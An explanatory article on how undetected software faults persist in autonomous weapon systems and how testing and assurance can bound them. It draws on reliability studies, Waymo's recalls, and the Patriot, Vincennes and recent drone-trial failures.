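# Residual undetected faults in autonomous weapon systems and how assurance can bound them

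## What faults and failures are in an autonomous weapon

The United States Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Armed forces test these weapons before using them, but the software, like other complex software, may still contain defects that nobody has found. With an autonomous weapon, unlike most military software, a person has little or no chance to notice a wrong output before it does harm. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Peys, 2025) explains that the user does not choose the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike, which depend on what the sensors detect and on a generalized "target profile".

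Some of these weapons are decades old. The Phalanx gun, which American warships have carried since 1980, can use its own radar to find, track and fire on incoming missiles while a crew member watches and can stop it. Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until its sensors find a target. It homes in on the emissions of an air-defence radar and dives into the radar. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (International Committee of the Red Cross, 2026) describes the present use of autonomous weapons as directed against missiles, radars and warships, generally where civilians are absent, and often under human supervision.

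States have argued for years over which weapons count as autonomous. A guided missile that flies itself to a target an operator has picked is usually only semi-autonomous, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) classes "fire and forget" missiles this way. The same primer noted in March 2026 that international forums still had no agreed definition. In its *Rolling text* (2025), the GGE on LAWS, a United Nations group of governmental experts, had provisionally defined autonomous weapons as systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the group's September 2026 session, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended, and that it still covers a weapon that picks its own targets from within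 a class.

### From a dormant defect to a wrong attack

In engineering, a fault is a defect in the specification, code, learned model or design that can cause a failure under some conditions. A failure is an event in which the system does something other than what it should. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) adds an intermediate step, the error, which is a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is dormant until some input activates it, producing an error.

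In a hypothetical case, a commander sends a loitering munition to attack air-defence radars within a defined area. The munition's software records a position and a label, such as "air-defence radar", for each transmitter it detects. The designers specified that the software should reassess the label whenever the position changes, but the programmer missed one case. If a radar stops transmitting and another transmitter comes on within two seconds, along nearly the same bearing, the software updates the position but keeps the old label. This omission is a fault. It is present in every copy of the munition, but on almost every flight it has no effect.

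One evening an air-defence crew switches off its radar, and a second later a fishing port further along the same bearing switches on its traffic radar. This activates the fault, and the file now contains an error, the port's position under a military label. The error has had no effect outside the system yet and may never have one. The military radar may come back on and overwrite the entry, or the port may lie outside the box, in which case a simple position check stops the attack. Such a check is a runtime monitor, a simpler component that watches the main system in operation and blocks or replaces unsafe actions. If the port lies inside the box and the entry is not overwritten, the munition selects the harbour radar, which is a failure, and dives on it. The strike is an unintended engagement, an attack on a person or object that the commander and operator did not mean to attack.

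Many failures are less harmful, such as when a loitering munition finds no target and drops into the sea. Avižienis and colleagues grade failures by comparing the harm with the benefit of correct service. In a minor failure the two are similar in size, while in a catastrophic one the harm is orders of magnitude greater. Doing nothing is nearly always a minor failure for a loitering munition, but when a ship's gun does nothing about a missile a few seconds away, it may lead to the loss of the ship. Designers therefore cannot treat holding fire as the safe response to every doubt.

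### Why a fixed program fails by chance

The munition's program is deterministic, meaning that it does the same thing every time given the same inputs and internal state. It also does not wear out. Assigning it a probability of failure may therefore seem odd.

The randomness comes from the situations the weapon meets. The air-defence crew and the harbour staff act without coordinating, so no one can predict when their actions will combine to trigger a fault. Avižienis and colleagues observe that most development faults left in large, complex software are elusive in this way, because they are activated by rare combinations of internal state and outside requests that engineers may find very hard to reproduce.

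A system's operational profile describes how often each situation x arises in use, as a share Q(x) of all occasions. Let F be the set of situations in which the program fails. The probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system fails on one occasion that calls for it to act, is the sum of Q(x) over all the situations in F. The program determines F, while Q depends on the world and on where the commander chooses to send the weapon.

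The probability of failure on demand can change greatly with Q, even if the code stays the same. In a made-up example, each flight is one demand, and the fatal sequence occurs on one flight in 100,000 over empty desert but on one in 500 along a busy coast. If nine flights in ten are over desert, the probability of failure on demand is 0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.000209, or about one in 4,800. If every flight is along the coast, it rises to one in 500. A trial of 1,000 flights would have about a 1% chance of revealing the fault if flown over desert, and about an 86% chance if flown along the coast.

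A failure probability quoted without its operational profile therefore means very little. A good record against missiles over open sea applies only to that profile. This matters for safety because the ICRC warns of a trend towards looser limits on where, and against what, forces may use autonomous weapons.

Residual risk is a wider concept that covers both the chance and the severity of harm remaining after all safety measures. On the figures above, 1,000 coastal flights would result in two wrong attacks on average. Whether those attacks wreck two antennas or kill a dozen people depends on who is standing nearby, which work on the software cannot determine.

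### Where the faults come from

The missed case in the munition's program is a coding fault. It would be a specification fault if the designers had told the programmer to keep the old label for two seconds so that the munition could keep working through brief losses of signal. The code would then match the specification, and the munition would still hit the port. As Avižienis and colleagues note, people often recognise a specification fault only from its consequences, because until then the system has met its specification.

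Specifications for autonomous behaviour are unusually hard to write. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that the requirements test officials receive are often incomplete, inconsistent or untestable. It gives the example of a robot arm that one requirement tells to grasp a tool and another forbids to touch objects. Replacing the ban with a list of things to avoid does not help much, because no list can include everything that may enter the workspace. Human operators fill such gaps without noticing, but a program cannot, because it has only what its designers made explicit.

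Other faults come from interactions between components. The munition's direction finder might be accurate to two degrees, as its maker promised, while the team that wrote the tracking software assumed half a degree. Each part passes its own tests, but the assembled munition can mistake one transmitter for another nearby. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that integrated systems can fail "despite 'fully functioning' components", and gives the naval example of an acoustic communications array that interferes with the sonar on the same vehicle.

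Faults can also lie in the interface between the weapon and its operators. If the planning screen accepts map coordinates in two formats and does not show which one is in use, an operator will eventually mark the wrong area. The mistake is the operator's, but the design that allows it without a warning is a fault that was already present. Automatic classification and operators' reliance on it both contributed to the 2003 accidents in which American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft.

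### Faults in a learned model

Suppose the designers now add a camera and a target recogniser that must confirm that the target is a military radar before the munition dives. Developers train this component rather than writing rules for it. They collect pictures, label them, and run a procedure that adjusts millions of numerical parameters until the outputs mostly match the labels.

Someone could in principle write down the right behaviour of the file-keeping program for every case and compare the code with it, but nobody can do this for the recogniser. The number of possible grey-scale pictures of just 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has more than 24,000 digits. No one has a rule for saying which of them show an air-defence radar, so the recogniser is trained on labelled pictures instead. These pictures stand in for the specification, but they cover only a tiny fraction of what the camera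 may see. The Department of Defense guidebook takes a similar position on battlefield scenarios. It describes full prior knowledge of the scenarios an autonomous system may meet as "effectively impossible", and states that performance in untested scenarios is unknown where components are black boxes.

Developers accept a recogniser with a known rate of mistakes, say two pictures in a hundred. One wrong label within that rate cannot be traced to a defective line of code that a programmer could fix. In the vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues, it is an error, a wrong state inside the system, which becomes a failure only if the munition acts on it. "Fault" fits better where the mistakes cluster. Suppose the recogniser takes nearly every civilian antenna on a trailer for a military one because the training pictures contained no such antennas. These mistakes have an identifiable cause and a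 set of conditions that triggers them. Developers can retrain the recogniser on new pictures, but this also changes its outputs for old ones and may introduce new clusters of mistakes.

Deciding how dense a cluster must be to count as a fault requires judgement. So does identifying faults in ordinary software, since Avižienis and colleagues define any fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. Identifying a failure depends less on judgement, because they measure failure against the function the system is meant to perform rather than the written description of that function. A munition that hits a harbour radar has therefore failed even if no one specified what a harbour radar looks like.

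### What does not count as a residual fault

A residual fault is a fault that is still present and unknown when the system enters service. Commanders can manage a known limitation by narrowing the system's operating envelope, which is the set of places, times, targets and conditions in which it may act. For example, if trials show that a munition's camera is unreliable in fog, they can keep the munition out of fog. The GGE on LAWS text proposes limits of this kind on target types, duration, area and number of engagements. Such limits can exclude the conditions that trigger an unknown fault only by luck or by being very tight.

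Random hardware breakdowns also happen at different times in different units, as parts wear out or crack, so a second identical part is a real safeguard. A second copy of the same program gives little protection against a fault that the same inputs reliably trigger, because both copies contain it. For such faults, Avižienis and colleagues call for separately designed versions. If a commander sends ten of the munitions towards the same port, several may dive on the harbour radar together in a common-mode failure, which is the failure of several units from one shared cause.

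Enemy interference is harder to separate from faults. The Department of Defense counts jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure. A jammer is not a defect in the weapon, but an outside attack usually needs an internal weakness to exploit, as Avižienis and colleagues stress, and that weakness may well be a residual fault. An enemy can also make a failure more likely than it would be by chance. An air-defence crew that has learned of the labelling fault can deliberately switch its radar off whenever the harbour radar is about to start, so that the one-in-500 coincidence happens routinely.

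Deliberate misuse is not a fault or failure of the weapon. If a commander sets the target area around a port in order to destroy its civilian radar, and the weapon destroys it, the weapon has done what he intended, though the act may be a crime.

### Verification, validation and the unknown remainder

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that the specified system does what its users need. Verification could catch the munition's coding fault, because the code departs from the specification, but not the version in which the designers themselves specified the two-second delay. To find that fault, someone has to fly the munition near a busy harbour, or at least consider that it might be used near one. The learned recogniser has no complete specification to verify against, so much of the checking has to be done by validation on samples, and the result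 is only as good as the match between the samples and the operational profile.

Neither activity can produce a list of the residual faults, because those faults are by definition undetected. Testers can instead try to bound how often they will cause failures, by calculating an upper confidence bound from test results. If the test campaign were repeated many times, bounds calculated this way would exceed the true failure probability in a stated share of the campaigns, such as 95%. The bound applies to the conditions of the test, so anyone relying on it in the field has to argue that the conditions of use are close enough. That reasoning goes in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

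Diplomats have not yet specified how reliable these weapons must be. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a draft report that would require their identification, selection and engagement functions to be "adequately predictable and reliable", with testing in realistic and variable environments. One failure in 500 flights might be adequate for a weapon that attacks missiles over open water, but it seems inadequate for one that circles over a port.

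## Faults found after testing in software and driverless cars

Engineers can study the faults that came to light after a program passed its tests, though they cannot count those still hidden. The best-known data come from IBM, where Edward Adams analysed defects that customers had run into while using the company's large software products. In 1984 he published estimates of how often these defects caused trouble. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that about a third of the faults caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

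A tester who ran one of these programs for a year would have had about a 1 in 5,000 chance of seeing a particular fault of this kind. Customers found these faults because so many of them ran the same program. If 5,000 customers run a program all year, a fault with that rate appears about once among them.

Together, 1,000 rare faults would make a program fail about once every five years, but removing any one of them would make no difference that a user could notice. Adams found that most of the benefit of preventive repair came from a fairly small number of high-rate faults, which appeared early in a product's service life. Since a repair can introduce a new fault, he thought a typical customer should leave most faults found later unrepaired until they caused a problem.

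Adams's data cover only faults that somebody found, so they give a lower limit on how many the products contained at release. The rarest faults are the most likely to be missing from the data. A low failure rate also does not indicate how severe the failures are, and many of these faults may have had only minor effects, such as a spoiled print job.

### Why debugging yields less and less

Littlewood and Strigini examined the test record of a command and control system. Each time the program failed, the testers found and corrected the fault, then continued testing. A statistical model used the times between failures to estimate the mean time to the next one.

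| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Test time divided by mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total test time grew almost twelvefold while the mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. By the end, total test time was seventy times the mean time to the next failure.

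Testing finds frequent faults first. If a fault causes an average of r failures per hour and the test inputs resemble those of real use, the chance that the fault stays hidden through t hours of testing is e^(−rt). A fault that causes a failure once in ten hours on average has about one chance in 22,000 of staying hidden through 100 hours of testing, while one that causes a failure once in 1,000 hours has a 90% chance. As testers fix the frequent faults, they wait longer for each failure, and each correction removes a smaller part of the remaining unreliability.

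Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that this is one program and one model, although they saw the same pattern consistently in their other work. They also question the assumption in most such models that every correction succeeds. A bad correction can make a program less reliable, with no limit on how much, and the only way they see to rule this out is to run the corrected program for a long time.

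Testers who debug a program once meet each fault only once, so they cannot distinguish chance from a pattern in the results. In *Software reliability*, a study Boeing did for NASA, Nagel and Skrivan (1982) therefore debugged the same programs repeatedly. They fed random inputs to a program, compared its outputs with those of an established program, and corrected each fault when it first caused a failure. They then put all the faults back and started again with new random inputs, for fifty runs in all.

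One of their programs, A1, was a missile-tracking simulation. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, list its failure probability per input over six successive versions as 0.98, 0.107, 0.0026, 0.0021, 0.0012 and 0.00077. The first two corrections cut the probability by a factor of nearly 400, and the next three by a factor of 3.4. The sixth version still failed on about one input in 1,300. At that rate, a control program that reads ten inputs a second would fail about every two minutes if its inputs were as varied as the random test inputs.

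Nagel, Scholz and Skrivan (1984), in *Software Reliability*, extended the work to six new programs and used more experienced programmers. One programmer, with over twenty years in the field, wrote a program for satellite calculations that contained at least fifteen faults. The most common fault caused a failure on 47% of inputs, and the rarest on about four in a million. Three of the fifteen appeared in only one of the fifty runs. A team that debugged the program once, as teams normally do, would very probably have delivered it with all three faults still in it.

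The experimenters also reran two earlier satellite programs with locations concentrated near the equator instead of spread evenly over the globe. One fault from the earlier study never appeared in the new runs, even though the code had not changed, because the new operational profile did not trigger it.

Some programs had far fewer faults. The programmer responsible for the fifteen faults also wrote a program that sorts points into clusters. Its one known fault was a failure to allow for an input with only a single point. After correcting it, the experimenters ran another 25,000 inputs without a failure. This program solved a different problem from the satellite program and was written in a different language, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference mattered more. The result does show that a small, well-defined program can have no faults that anyone can find after testing.

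### Separate programmers, shared mistakes

N-version programming guards against hidden faults by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote on the output. Avižienis, whose vocabulary of faults and errors appears in the previous section, helped to devise this method. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and they fail independently, the vote would fail to give the correct answer on only about three inputs in a million.

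Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption with a simple anti-missile program, which reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a version from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases to be accepted, so that one shared test would not filter the same faults out of all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a further version that had already undergone several million tests.

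The students' programs were good by ordinary standards. Six never failed, and all but four were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. The other twenty-one versions contained a total of 45 faults, none of which the acceptance test had detected. In one version, the programmer had typed y[i] instead of y[j] in a function call, and the program failed on 1,297 of the million cases. A fault with that failure rate has about a 77% chance of passing 200 random tests.

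Knight and Leveson considered 200 cases a realistic amount of testing, because each case represented an unusual radar event that would be expensive to stage in a trial. If such an event occurs every ten minutes, a million cases correspond to about twenty years of service. At that rate, the mistyped letter would cause a failure every five or six days.

Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, and eight versions failed together on two of them. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) puts the expected number of joint failures at about 127 if the failures had been independent. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

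Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases with limited-precision arithmetic. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. A common teacher cannot explain the shared mistakes, because all the shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed involved versions from both universities.

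Knight and Leveson recorded a failure if any of 241 results was wrong. Only one of those results was the decision to launch, and the rest were intermediate steps. The failure counts therefore do not show how often a version would have launched an interceptor at nothing or let a missile through.

Avižienis and three of his former students raised other objections to the experiment. They argued that the students who took part in it had worked casually on a small class project with too little testing, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six versions of a flight-control program, the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

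In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their critics were wrong to count identical faults, because two different faults can make two versions fail on the same input. They added that the critics had not tested whether failures were independent. Their own versions failed on only 0.07% of cases on average, which they considered comparable with industrial software. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, had since repeated the analysis on twenty programs from four universities and also rejected independence.

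That repetition makes it hard to defend independence as a general assumption. The objection about scale is stronger, because the versions averaged 554 lines and professional teams working on a large system might share fewer or more mistakes than students. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had studied, and they never claimed that voting was useless. On average, groups of three of their versions failed about one-seventeenth as often as single versions.

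*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Pairing 23 models with three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200-case acceptance test. Two or more of the 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, where 115 were expected. The overlap persisted across languages and agents. Voting in groups of three still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and about two-thirds of the possible groups never failed.

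Knight and Leveson had found no ambiguity in the specification that explained the faults their versions shared. Ron and colleagues gave the agents the same specification and traced most of the failures to parts of it that were hard or ambiguous. Both findings can be right, since people and AI models may misread different passages. Where the specification causes the fault, writing more versions from it offers little protection. If the designers of the munition in the previous section had specified that it should keep an old label for two seconds, every version that followed the specification would vote to attack the harbour radar.

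### Driverless cars after 271 million miles

These laboratory programs were tiny compared with the software of a driverless car, which has to interpret camera, radar and laser data on busy streets. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs the largest American fleet of such cars and publishes its crash record. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is a reduction of 82%, and the reduction for crashes with serious injuries or deaths is 95%.

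Waymo chose the method of comparison, which includes raising the human figure for injury crashes to account for those not reported to police. However, an independent study of an earlier period by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found similar results. The cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. This record is evidence against the claim that complex autonomous software is always dangerous.

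Faults have kept appearing in the same cars. In December 2025 Waymo recalled them because they had illegally passed stopped school buses. In May 2026 it recalled about 3,800 after one drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) describes a third recall in June. Cars in California and Arizona had driven past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones, some with work under way, in more than a dozen incidents since early April. Waymo restricted freeway driving and updated the software.

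The problem came back in November. California barred the cars from its freeways after a series of incidents in active construction zones, and Waymo stopped using freeways throughout the country. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy the next day. Either the June update had missed some of the conditions that trigger the fault, or the cars contained another fault with a similar effect.

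The other November recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes the collision that led to it, in which a car was following an officer's directions when something briefly blocked the officer from view. Hand-directed traffic and blocked views are both common on city streets, but a test team could easily have tried each without trying them together. The hypothetical munition has a similar weakness, since it also goes wrong when a signal disappears at the wrong moment.

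Waymo finished updating the cars for that fault on 6 November, but an update may not fix the fault it targets. American regulators are investigating whether the school-bus update failed, because most of the violations they know of happened after Waymo had installed it. Littlewood and Strigini raised this difficulty with models that assume every correction works.

The faults are compatible with the low crash rate. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents in the November recall, so these failures do not appear in its injury statistics. A car that wrongly enters a closed lane can often still brake for a worker or a parked truck, but a munition that has selected the wrong target and dived has no later chance to avoid harm. The 82% figure also comes from a comparison with human drivers on surface streets, so it offers little evidence about freeways, where the construction-zone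 failures occurred.

The size of the fleet helped to expose these faults. A dozen or so incidents in about two months among nearly 3,900 cars is roughly one per car every several decades, although some cars will have used freeways far more than others. A company with ten test cars might have waited years for its first incident. Passengers, police and other drivers can also see what Waymo's cars do and report it. Few autonomous weapons are used or watched this much in peacetime, and a loitering munition that hits the wrong target usually destroys itself and much of the evidence that would explain the error.

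## Failures of weapon systems in trials and combat

Armed forces publish far less about how their weapons fail than Waymo publishes about how its cars fail. Most of the good evidence comes from a few official inquiries, usually into deaths among a country's own forces or those of an ally. Three of the best-documented failures involved the Patriot, an American surface-to-air missile system with an automatic mode in which it fires unless an operator stops it. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to fire at an incoming missile, and in 2003 Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft.

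### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and wounded 97 other people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. Alpha Battery, the Patriot unit protecting the nearby air base, never launched an interceptor.

The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, traced the failure to the arithmetic in the battery's control computer. Its report, *Patriot Missile Software Problem* (1992), describes how the battery tracks a target. When the radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the missile should appear next and marks out an area of sky around that point. The system ignores everything outside this area, called the range gate. If it finds an object inside, it confirms the track and can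 fire.

The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. The Patriot's clock counted the time since start-up in whole tenths of a second, which the program converted into seconds. One-tenth has no exact binary form, and the computer worked with only 24 binary digits, so the calculated time fell behind by about a ten-millionth of a second at every tick. GAO's figures show how the error grew.

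| Hours since start-up | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Army officials told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%, which happened after about 20 hours of operation. Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours.

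The designers built the Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. They expected units to move often and operate for only a few hours in one place. In Saudi Arabia, the batteries stayed in fixed positions, ran for days and faced missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound. The shift of the gate is proportional to both the target's speed and the running time, so the faster missiles and longer running times both made the fault worse.

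A long wait after start-up triggered the failure, and trial organisers have good reason to cut out waiting. A test team could therefore have staged a thousand mock attacks without a miss from this cause, if each came within a few hours of start-up. After the real attack, the Army ran an endurance test to check that long running times did not cause other problems.

The Army knew about the fault by the day of the attack. Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their Patriots, and on 11 February the American project office learned from the Israeli data that there was a 20% shift after eight hours. American commanders also had recorders but had decided not to use them because they feared the devices might shut the system down. The project office wrote a correction and released it on 16 February. It did not use the Israeli figures to calculate when a battery would become useless, although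 a 20% shift in eight hours implies a 50% shift in 20 hours.

On 21 February the office warned users that "very long run times" could cause a shift, but didn't say how long that was. Officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. Restarting the system would have reset the clock and took 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the Scud attack.

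The fault was therefore residual when the Patriot entered service, but by the time it caused deaths, only the crew still did not know about it. Finding a fault protects people only once the correction, or at least a precise warning, has reached every unit. This can take a long time in wartime. The Army changed the Patriot's software six times during the conflict, and each installation put a battery out of action for at least an hour or two.

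### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriots did much better against missiles in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, counted eight of those engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But American units made eleven engagements in all, and the other two destroyed friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew.

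The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March, Greenwich time. The Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew fired in self-defence, killing both men in the aircraft. The Register (2004) reported that Britain's Ministry of Defence linked the accident to a failure of the Tornado's "identification friend or foe" system, which answers coded radio queries to show that the aircraft is friendly. The ministry also described the American crew as inexperienced, heavily reliant on technology and short of equipment that could have helped them recognise the aircraft.

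Commanders responded with a precaution that led to the second shootdown. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, writes that units began to keep their launchers on standby. This gave commanders time for a second look, because the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

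Some days later, interference between radars produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries under that headquarters were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor flew towards the false track, and its seeker switched on near the end of the flight and locked onto a Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The pilot, Nathan White, died instantly.

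After the false track appeared, the launcher and the interceptor worked as designed. The danger came from combining automatic mode with an order that sounded like preparation. Commanders had adopted this procedure during the war, so prewar tests are unlikely to have covered it. Adding a safeguard changes the system that testers approved, even if the code stays the same.

The misclassification of aircraft, on the other hand, had shown up in a series of operational tests, according to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). Developers had not fully corrected the problem in later software, and crew training and operating procedures did not include the warnings. The Defense Science Board noted that the identification system had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. These were known weaknesses rather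 than residual faults, and better testing would have added little to what the Army already knew.

The crews were poorly prepared to compensate. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that it had trained Patriot officers for twelve years to concentrate on ballistic missiles. Their ability to track everything else in the sky had deteriorated. The Army's board of inquiry criticised training built on rote drills and called the Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

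Hawley is not neutral, because he had warned in 1992 against relying on the automatic mode and the shootdowns vindicated him. But the Defense Science Board reached much the same view. It found that the system's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks. During the 30-day campaign, there were nine missile engagements and about 41,000 coalition aircraft flights. As at Dhahran, the operational profile was very different from the one the Army had prepared for.

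The board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged. Counting the loss of the F/A-18 as an operator's mistake also makes the Patriot's own record look better in accident statistics, but another crew with the same training and displays might well have given the same order.

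After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a unit to request permission. Hawley believes the decision effectively took the Patriot out of the war, and that it was lucky no more missiles came.

### Two accidents that software probably did not cause

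On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a computerised system that tracks aircraft and guides missiles. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed. Its recordings showed an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members nevertheless reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship, and the captain authorised the launch based on those reports.

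The inquiry concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably distorted how the Vincennes crew read their data. The system's data were correct, unlike in 2003, when people accepted a wrong classification from the Patriot system. The Vincennes case is a reason not to treat human approval as a complete answer to software faults. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, calls the need for a person to authorise each engagement a natural fail-safe, but accepts that people also make fatal mistakes in war.

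The design of the Vincennes' displays was partly to blame. The large screens in front of the captain showed where the aircraft was but not its altitude, which the crew had to read as a number on a smaller display. Such a layout may be an interface fault even if every number shown is correct.

The cause of a South African accident is harder to establish. In October 2007 a 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun swung off its line during a live-fire exercise at Lohatlha and killed nine soldiers. Early press reports pointed to the gun's computer, and writers on autonomous weapons have often cited it as the work of a robot cannon. South Africa's defence minister later announced that a military inquiry had blamed a mechanical failure in which a small pin broke. Because the cause is disputed, the accident is poor evidence about software, but it shows how much harm a gun can do in the second or so before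 anyone reacts.

### Drone boats, falling drones and desert heat

Most recent failures have happened in trials of uncrewed boats and aircraft, and journalists rather than inquiries have revealed them. In July 2025 the United States Navy was testing drone boats off California when one of them stalled. While officials tried to fix a software problem, a second boat ran into its side, jumped over the deck and landed back in the water. Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, also described a test some weeks earlier in which a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea. Rescuers picked him up, and he declined medical attention.

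An unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error. Part of the problem was communication between the boats' onboard systems and the autonomy software, which came from other suppliers. This would be an interaction fault. The Navy and both boat-builders declined to comment, so the only public account of the cause is anonymous, and there is no public technical report.

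The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* summarises November 2025 reports of failures at Anduril, an American company that makes drones and the software to run them. In May 2025, more than a dozen drone boats running the company's Lattice software failed to follow their instructions and shut down to idle. In August, a mechanical problem damaged the engine of an uncrewed fighter jet before a planned test flight. That month, an interceptor drone also crashed in Oregon and started a fire that burned 22 acres.

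In November, two of Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry explosives, crashed during Air Force tests in Florida. Mid Bay News reported that one fell about 8,000 feet straight to the ground and the other spiralled down soon afterwards.

These incidents have little in common except the manufacturer. According to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Anduril attributed the boats' trouble to a software fault, which it said it corrected before testing resumed. A separate software fault made an Altius launch tube recoil dangerously, but routine checks caught it before a demonstration. The jet's engine trouble was mechanical. In Ukraine the main problem was Russian jamming, and Anduril said electronic warfare there had cut many drones' effective hit rates to 10 or 15%. The reports on the Florida crashes and the Oregon fire do not establish a cause.

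Stopping, as the idling boats did, is not always safe. In the collision off California, a moving boat hit a stationary one.

The largest recent trial took place from 20 to 29 July 2026 at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert. It involved nearly 10,000 troops from five countries and more than 90 technologies, concepts and formations, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*. Temperatures reached 50.5 degrees Celsius.

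Heat caused many of the problems soldiers noticed. Lithium-ion batteries performed poorly, and Anduril's Bolt-M attack drone overheated if it hovered too long. Senior officers told DefenseScoop that soldiers had soaked T-shirts in ice and laid them over hot equipment (*More reach, more to carry, more to learn*, 2026). Drones also lost radio contact with their operators behind ridges, and jamming by the mock enemy disrupted the video until pilots flew higher.

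Commanders can plan around these limitations now that they are known. The part played by software or the operators is harder to determine. The Army kept manufacturers out of the training area so that soldiers would fight without their help. This made the trial more realistic but left the companies unable to tell a malfunction from a mistake by a soldier with little training. When one soldier described a 30-second delay with the Rogue 1 drone, its maker, Teledyne, called the report "suspect" and asked what that user's specific problem had been.

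Army evaluators had a better method for such disputes: comparing soldiers' reports with the digital logs. But they concentrated on the new command network, and none of the soldiers DefenseScoop interviewed said their drones were connected to it.

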